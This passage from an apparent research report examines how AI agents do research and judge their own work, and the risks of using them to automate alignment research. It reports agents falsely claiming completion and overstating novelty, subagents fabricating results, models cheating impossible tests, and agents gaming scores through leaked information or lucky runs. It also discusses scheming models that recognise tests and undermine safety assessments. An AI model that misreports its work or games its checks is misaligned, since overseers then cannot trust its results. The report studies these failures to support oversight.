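The evaluating agents repeatedly reported success when the experiments had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the agents reading summaries written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. An optimistic early summary could therefore influence every later judgment, including the claims in the paper. Claude Code called work the "first ever paper" in its area regardless of the results. Trehan and Chopra suspect that this comes from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this.

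The successful project produced a paper about why a plausible detection method fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The paper's cautious conclusion is weak evidence that the agents could judge their own results, because people had used Claude Code to edit the paper, partly to tone down its claims. People also ended most of the failed experiments.

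Four projects are too few to show how common these faults are, and the models are more than a year old. But InnovationEval found overstated results and novelty in much newer models, so better models alone probably haven't removed the problem.

### Claims of completion on 97 scientific tasks

Agents also claim too much when the data are fixed and the task specifies what to deliver. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 tasks from chemistry, biology and materials science. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It has to measure the open area in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare two groups statistically, and submit the program, two tables, two graphs and a report.

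A system passed a task only if its whole package met every requirement. The best systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, passed 20 of the 97 tasks, and the weakest passed three. Average scores with partial credit were much higher, between 67.5 and 87.9 out of 100. In electrochemistry and environmental science, one system averaged 94.9, yet no system passed any task.

The researchers then looked at the final messages from 970 runs in which ten of the models used the same scaffold, Claude Code. Words suggesting completion appeared in 90.1% of the runs that passed, but also in 75.5% of those that failed.

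| Final message | Runs | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested completion | 750 | 109 | 14.5% |
| Did not | 220 | 12 | 5.5% |
| All runs | 970 | 121 | 12.5% |

Reading that the work was complete should therefore have raised a reader's estimate of success only from 12.5% to 14.5%. As a predictor of success, this wording has an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The absence of such wording was somewhat more informative, but more than a fifth of all runs ended without it.

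Completion language was a little less common in the lowest-scoring runs. It appeared in 61.2% of runs that scored below 50, and in more than 78% of failed runs in every higher range. Tool-use errors did not help identify failures. They occurred in 94.2% of successful runs and 80.7% of failed ones, as agents often hit an error and recovered from it.

The count probably overstates how many agents made a false claim. The researchers searched for wording, so they may have counted messages that called the analysis complete but admitted a gap elsewhere. The agents also could not see the detailed grading rules, and some may have missed a requirement they could not check exactly. Apodex, the company behind the study, also tested its own model, but that model passed at most 12.4% of the tasks, so the scoring shows no obvious favoritism.

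## Choosing a research direction and knowing when to drop it

Careful measurement can show whether an experiment worked, but not which idea was worth testing or how much negative evidence justifies dropping it. Most benchmarks make these decisions for the agent by supplying a question, a baseline and a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues left the decisions to the agents. They gave each agent the research question of an unpublished paper, several days and a large budget, then had the researchers who wrote the paper review the result.

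### Six days on someone else's question

Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent works on the same question as the original authors but can't see their paper. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The authors have spent months on the question, so they can judge in detail whether the agent made progress. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same submissions, they disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Anyone can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

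Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The persona project was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The alarm project was about a family of models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can get worse without warning when new data differ from earlier data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

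Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 for its own model use, separate credits for GPUs, and full internet access, and it could check its spending and the clock at any time. The agents originally had five days. Both handed in drafts that fell below the bar for acceptance in their own reviews, so the researchers gave them a sixth day. An author of each original paper then filled in the conference's review form.

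| Criterion | Persona project | Alarm project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way, so they may have judged the papers more harshly than other reviewers would have. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. Still, neither paper was a borderline case, and the objections were specific enough for other experts to check.

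Engineering problems did not hold the agents back. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU servers, and the only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in the scaffold. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

### Dropping ideas after weak tests

Both reviewers also found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents went wrong in how they tested those hypotheses.

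The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. It had also planned to show that trained traits carry over to behavior it hadn't trained for, but dropped that claim after one early test found no effect. The alarm agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. After seeing agents rush in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had added a rule against writing the paper in the first 48 hours. But a subagent, a separate session of the model working on part of the task, could waive the rule by declaring the exploration sufficient.

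The tests themselves were small and used data that the agents had written, picked by hand or altered artificially. A failed test of this kind is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of working. A good experiment detects a working idea 90% of the time and a small one only 30% of the time, and both wrongly report success for 5% of ideas that don't work. After a failure,

P(works | good experiment failed) = 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

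P(works | small experiment failed) = 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

An agent would be right to drop the idea if it failed in the good experiment, but a failure in the small one hardly changes the idea's chances. The difference between the two experiments is even larger when an agent draws a general conclusion from several failures. The table assumes six independent ideas like this one.

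| | Before testing | After six failed small experiments | After six failed good experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular idea works | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| Chance that at least one of the six works | 74% | 64% | 14% |

The alarm agent drew this kind of general conclusion after its six failures. It argued that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat one that ignored them, and wrote a paper on this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, but added that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent may therefore have been right to drop each idea after it failed but wrong to generalize from the failures, since its claim also covered ideas it had never tried.

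The runs show that agents dropped ideas for poor reasons, but not that those ideas would have succeeded. In InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 abandoned a training method that human researchers had already shown to work, which is better evidence of an agent dropping a good idea.

Weak tests can also make an idea look better than it is. The alarm agent recommended replacing its six failed approaches with a simpler alarm based only on the model's predictions. This alarm had an AUROC of 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes in data (0.5 is chance).

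The early rejections did more harm because each agent tested its most ambitious hypothesis first, so every rejection left it with a more modest one. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents ended up with very thorough evidence for findings that hardly mattered.

### What the agents did with bad reviews

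The agents had plenty of warning that their drafts were flawed. Each could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human experts later named.

| Project | Expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
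| Persona | Counting trait-typical words after training on such words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Persona | The prose is dense and heavily hedged | One hedged passage runs to 40 lines and argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Alarm | A few failed signals don't show that none exist | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
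| Alarm | The proposed method copies earlier work | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |

The agents judged their work fairly well but acted poorly on those judgments. They responded to criticism of their basic design by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, until they could at least describe the paper as honest. They also ran more experiments. After a first review of 3 out of 10, the persona agent compared its method with a rival one under equal conditions and accepted the result, which overturned the paper's main claim. On the extra day, it spent nine hours testing one new method, which also failed, and then it stopped. Neither agent went back to the beginning to look for a different way to answer the question.

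Kirgis and colleagues attribute part of this to how the agents set priorities. The experts singled out the choice of data as a fundamental problem, while the self-reviews listed it among many lesser complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The self-reviews' verdicts were also too mild. Most were "Weak Reject", which suggests that revision could be enough, but the experts thought the papers needed a new approach.

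The task may also have discouraged a restart. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed, much like ChatGPT in the second round of First Proof. But they could have started over by opening subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and they often used subagents for other work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same runs, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) mention that their coauthors still disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they locked on to an early belief and could no longer use feedback.

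When AI reviewing tools disagreed about a paper, the agents relied on the most favorable review. They had access to three tools, and one of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, even though the other tools and the agents' own reviews were far less favorable. This is the same problem as relying on the luckiest of ten runs, because the highest of several noisy reviews will usually be higher than the paper deserves. One agent never used its single paid credit for refine.ink, which the researchers considered the strongest of the three tools.

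Kirgis and colleagues see signs that models review research better than they produce it, but warn that they can't establish how accurate the reviews were. It is therefore unclear whether agents already review their own work well and only need to act on those reviews. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. The overlap in the table is some evidence of real discernment, particularly on the alarm agent's leap from six failures to a general claim. Other complaints in the table, such as unclear writing, would fit many weak papers. Testing the reviewer properly would require good papers too, to see whether it accepts them.

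### Stopping with money and time left

The persona agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the alarm agent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. One agent said it had finished with seven hours left, even though its own reviewer had just rejected its paper. A researcher whose paper keeps getting rejected would normally use whatever time and money remained.

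The agents checked their budget frequently, according to the logs, so ignorance of it can't explain this. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have no sense of how much they can do in an hour. Models learn from text about people, who can barely revise a paper in seven hours, but an agent can reread and edit the whole paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

The agents' reports of their own results were mostly honest, unlike the InnovationEval write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The alarm agent also checked a replication that seemed to reverse its negative finding, and found a statistical error. Agents can evidently check carefully whether a result is true while paying little attention to whether it is worth having.

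### Can models tell a sound plan from a flawed one?

An agent that can't tell when a planned experiment is too weak will probably run it and believe the outcome. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such flaws in advance. It used 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Twelve models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test each hypothesis. The correct answers came from the conference reviewers' soundness scores. The benchmark includes only papers on which reviewers largely agreed, and counts the 641 with high scores as sound and the 458 with low scores as unsound.

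On average, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. In another trial, the prompt told the models to assume a proposal was unsound unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The table gives the average and the results for four of the models.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: sound approved | Ordinary prompt: unsound approved | Strict prompt: sound approved | Strict prompt: unsound approved |
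|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 72% | 66% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 74% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 98% | 76% | 61% |
| Average of all 12 | 92% | 74% | 36% | 20% |

A model's approval was therefore weak evidence that a proposal was sound. In this collection, 58% of all proposals were sound, compared with about 63% of those an average model approved with the ordinary prompt. With the strict prompt, the models rejected most of the bad proposals but also most of the good ones. When each verdict is treated as a forecast, the average AUROC was 0.59 with the ordinary prompt and 0.58 with the strict one, so the strict prompt changed how often the models approved proposals but did not generally make them better at telling good from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 0.63 to 0.69.

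GPT-5.4 discriminated best with the ordinary prompt, at 0.70, but with the strict prompt it rejected every sound proposal. With the strict prompt, it would still have judged both papers from the shadow evaluations correctly, which is the possibility Kirgis and colleagues warn about.

The conference reviewers had seen full papers with results, so they may have marked down some plans for faults that weren't visible in advance. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound.

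Approving weak plans can lead to dropping ideas too early. The persona agent accepted a small experiment as an adequate test, then accepted its null result as a reason to give up the claim. A better judge of experimental plans would have objected before the experiment ran, when a larger test was still feasible.

### Choosing between proposals

A sound plan may still not be worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, where progress is often hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

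The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about which proposal was better and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, gave scores that agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and none of the other models was clearly different from chance.

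Experts find this hard too. They agreed on only 53% of pairs before the discussions and filtering, so the 77% figure is for experts judging pairs with an unusually clear winner. The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' preferences, not how the projects would turn out. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, and a model that predicted their results perfectly could still score badly if the ones the researchers preferred tended to fail.

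Some of the models' errors came from bias, however. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were told not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18. Accuracy on such pairs matters for an agent working on a set question, because all of its candidate directions answer that question.

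Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, that score may be bad luck, but it could also come from a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share, such as the one for literal answers.

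### Predicted and actual success

A model's opinion of a research idea can be a poor guide to the idea's measured results. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave agents seven problems from machine-learning research competitions. A language model rated how innovative the agents' methods were, and these ratings did not match how well the methods performed. The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. The agents are now old, but the finding is still a reason not to use a model's rating of novelty in place of an experiment.

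AI systems seem to be worse at working out the details of an idea than at choosing its general direction. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with human-written papers in four areas of computer science. The models found the directions a field was working on but often failed to turn them into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that those ideas are weak rather than good ones that researchers overlooked, though experts may also undervalue an approach that nobody in their field has tried.

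The persona and alarm projects followed a similar course. The reviewers thought they might have chosen the same opening hypotheses as the agents, but problems began when the agents had to decide on datasets, measurements and comparisons.

Models are better at predicting the results of small steps within a project. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave models the description of a planned experiment, along with the project's earlier experiments and their scores, and asked them to predict the next score. It compared the predictions with 1,173 real results, measuring error as a multiple of the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61, and random variation between training runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' errors were about halfway between the two. An agent with this ability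 can skip some experiments whose results it can already predict. But the models in this test had earlier scores from the same project, which a researcher choosing between two new directions does not have.

### Would better scaffolds or newer models fix this?

A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objected that the shadow evaluations tested the scaffold, the software around the model, as much as the model itself. A scaffold could budget time, decide when to stop exploring and call in reviewers. When the study's twelve collaborators were asked before the runs whether a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

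To test the objection, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, a fresh session reviewed the draft and sent it back to work. This agent used its budget in the opposite way from the Opus agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for a full-scale test of the best candidate or for writing the paper. It did find and use a real dataset that had changed over time, which the Opus agent had mostly avoided doing. But it ran experiments too small to support conclusions, made no new contribution and again reported a negative result.

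This makes a fault in OpenClaw an unlikely explanation for everything that went wrong, but the evidence is one run on one question. The original authors reviewed only the two Opus papers. A bug also forced OpenClaw to restart the session 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The two runs failed in much the same way despite that difference.

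Before the main runs, the researchers had already tried several scaffold changes, including the minimum exploration time, without much success. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't address the main problems, which is the same habit that had misled the agents. Giving the model more reasoning did help, as pilot runs without it produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing.

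In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn tested a more promising scaffold. While an experiment ran, Claude Opus 5.0 could not sit idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens of thought. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it cancel the experiment. Setting these conditions beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result with a caveat. The model used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as with its ordinary scaffold, but the uncertainty range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

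The strongest evidence for newer models also comes from *TasteVal*. In its eight machine-learning tasks, the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job under the same limits and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. Multipliers for the leading models have doubled every three months since December 2025. Final scores have improved much more slowly and show no such acceleration, so models have recently improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result.

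These tasks give the agent a reliable score within minutes, which open research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human experts could still see their scores. Both models made their own tests instead. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the same difficulty with data they had made themselves.

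Newer models also show other habits seen in the shadow evaluations. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless the code was broken. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

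*TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it can't show whether a model would choose a good one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, studied that choice in political science and found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A leading scholar is a high standard, and questions in political science may have little in common with those in machine learning. Still, the result fits the wider pattern that models improve fastest at the parts of research where someone else has already chosen the question.

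The leading models have not yet been tested in the way that would settle this question. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but they were planning further runs with it, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For models released since then, the nearest evidence comes from ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Those tasks were not week-long research projects, so the results give little evidence of whether a newer agent would start over after its fifteenth rejection.

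## Why overconfidence matters for automating alignment research

AI companies plan to use agents for alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of this research resembles the persona and alarm projects, where nobody supplied a score and the agents had to judge what their own experiments showed. Mistakes could do far more harm in alignment research than in research on tables of data, where overrating a paper wastes some computing time. An agent that overrates the evidence for a new model's safety could help persuade a company to release a dangerous system.

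### The plan and its missing test

OpenAI expects that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and believes it will need AIs to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. Fortune (2026) describes the hope that models capable of building their successors will also find new ways to make those successors follow human intentions. Alignment researchers would then become more capable at the same pace as the systems they study. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption that more capable models will make alignment research correspondingly more productive.

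AI agents already do much of the work inside frontier AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 by the company's own estimate, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the main directions and decide whether to release a model, but they see little of the work in between. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The monitors mainly look for harmful behavior, so this figure doesn't show how carefully anyone checks the research results.

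The most important question about a new model is whether it will behave as intended when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely test this by giving it the opportunity. Researchers who want to make models more capable can test their work more easily, because they can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a tradeoff between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test but may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what the drug does in the body. A developer building an AI system to make money can move it gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one and learn from each loss. Alignment may have no such gradual path, because the most direct test of a superhuman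 model is to release it.

Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, probes of a model's activations, and small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in untested situations. The substitutes can fail badly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

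### How well-meaning agents could mislead everyone

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment without any of them intending harm. The researchers imagine a series of models in which each generation helps people study the next. This research produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

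Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first generation isn't scheming, so their argument doesn't involve deliberate sabotage. They also set aside the case where the research finds no solution and everyone knows it, which would not mislead anyone into releasing the model.

Some tasks that have no clear criteria for success are still easy to judge. People reliably recognize a bus in a photograph, even though they can't write down exact rules for doing so. On other tasks without clear criteria, human judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues think this second kind of task includes deciding what an honesty test implies about a far more capable model and deciding which research directions deserve more work. *TASTE* supports their view on research directions,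 since it found that even experts often disagreed about which safety proposal was better.

If people judge alignment research badly, agents that learn from their judgments will make mistakes too, and those mistakes will be hard to see. Because training rewards what reviewers approve of, it tends to remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues point to current models as a warning. On coding tasks that were impossible by design, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. The testers could easily count these failures because they knew the tasks had no honest solution, but they would not know whether an open alignment question has one.

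Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents to be worse. Agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry, and the research may eventually rely on ideas that people can't follow. Agents can also make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. First Proof has already found such errors, including a citation of a theorem that doesn't exist. These reasons don't establish how many hidden errors there are, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research *could* contain more errors than equivalent human work.

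Even if every paper is sound and states its own uncertainty correctly, the overall assessment can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Treated as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models acquire their behavior, and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

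In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. The last premise is that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the first clear sign of a mistaken assessment may be harm done by a model wrongly judged safe. This is probably the most debatable premise. If models improve gradually, the same error might first cause a small accident with a weaker model. Some failures do give warning: Pistillo and colleagues describe several incidents in 2026 in which leading companies lost control of agents they were using internally but could still contain the consequences. Whether dangerous failures will also give warning depends on how much experiments on today's models reveal about much more capable ones. A model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist correction would give no such warning.

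### Ten results and one conclusion

The effect of overconfidence on a safety assessment depends on how the results fit together. Suppose a company's case for releasing a model needs ten separate results, all of which have to hold. One might be that a certain test detects dishonesty, and another that the model can't recognize the test. If each result is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

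0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If each is really only 80% reliable, the chance is

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Here, overstating each result by 15 points overstates the whole case by 49 points. A 15-point gap is not extreme, since GLM-5.2 was overconfident by about that much on command-line tasks, and the three models on SWE-bench Pro were overconfident by more than twice as much.

No careful company would release a dangerous model on a case with a 60% chance of holding. For a case that depends on ten results to have a 95% chance of holding, each result has to be about 99.5% reliable. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the results become less reliable or more numerous.

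| Reliability of each result | All 3 hold | All 10 hold | All 30 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |

The difference between 99.5% and 95% is also hard to detect. Someone who carefully checked 20 results that were each 95% reliable would find no errors 36% of the time, and might conclude that the reliability was 99.5%. These figures are the chances that the argument holds, not that the model is safe, since a safe model may have a bad argument in its favor.

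Shared errors help an argument that needs all ten results to be right. Suppose the results all depend on one assumption that has a 15% chance of being false, and that they all fail if it is. If the assumption is true, each result has a 94% chance of being right. Each result is still about 80% reliable, but the chance that all ten hold is 0.85 × 0.94¹⁰, or 46%, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. The chance is higher because the failures tend to happen together, which makes it more likely that none occur.

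The danger comes when results are supposed to support one another, as in the example of the ten papers. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. A well-aligned model passes every test, while a misaligned one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the model passes all the tests and the tests are independent, each pass should roughly halve the remaining risk.

Now suppose that every test depends on the model not recognizing that it is a test. There is a 10% chance that a misaligned model can recognize them all, in which case it passes every time. The chance that it passes n tests is then m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ, instead of m = 0.5ⁿ, and the remaining risk is

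P(misaligned | passed n tests) = 0.2·m / (0.2·m + 0.8)

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 1 in 4 billion | 2.4% |

After ten tests, an assessor who overlooks the shared weakness underestimates the risk by a factor of 100. Another 20 tests with the same weakness make the error far worse, because the assessor's estimate keeps falling while the real risk hardly changes. One extra test without the weakness would halve the real risk. Lenders made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they relied on mortgage default models whose correlations came from years of rising house prices.

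The numbers in these examples are invented, but AI systems do share errors, such as the unsupported lemmas that two systems relied on in First Proof.

### Anthropic's automated researchers: April 2026

The strongest evidence that agents can do useful alignment research comes from two Anthropic studies that gave agents a numerical score to improve. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

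The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The student had to learn from the teacher's often mistaken answers, without seeing the true ones. The researchers measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with true answers − teacher's score)

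A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the true answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

This is an impressive result, but the comparison is uneven. The agents put in far more hours and could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test data part of the search, so the winning score is likely somewhat too high, as the best score from many training runs would be.

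The best method carried over to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise, so the near-perfect score on small models had not yet produced a gain on a large one. This was a weak test, because they tried only one idea and suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was to blame for the lack of a clear gain.

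The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, and others kept lucky runs or got information from the scoring system that it wasn't supposed to give. The researchers, none of whom had predicted these tricks, disqualified the entries they caught. But methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder questions reserved for testing. A test on unfamiliar questions may therefore fail to expose a shortcut if those questions contain the same pattern as the original data.

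When all nine agents started without a suggested direction, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each a different, deliberately vague starting point kept their ideas different. Copies of the same model may therefore share errors, since their opinions are not automatically independent.

### Anthropic's automated researchers: August 2026

The second study used more varied problems and better tests of whether the gains were real. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to please the user). Teams of five agents worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited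 to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve its score on every benchmark to score above zero overall. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would get 0, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give.

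The highest-scoring methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also improved scores on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model generates scenarios to provoke bad behavior and grades the responses. The methods reduced almost every fault in these tests too, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because nobody had used the Petri results to choose the methods, the results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behavior and did not merely fit the benchmarks.

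For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal for deception was only 20%. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results, which is a fairer sign of their ability.

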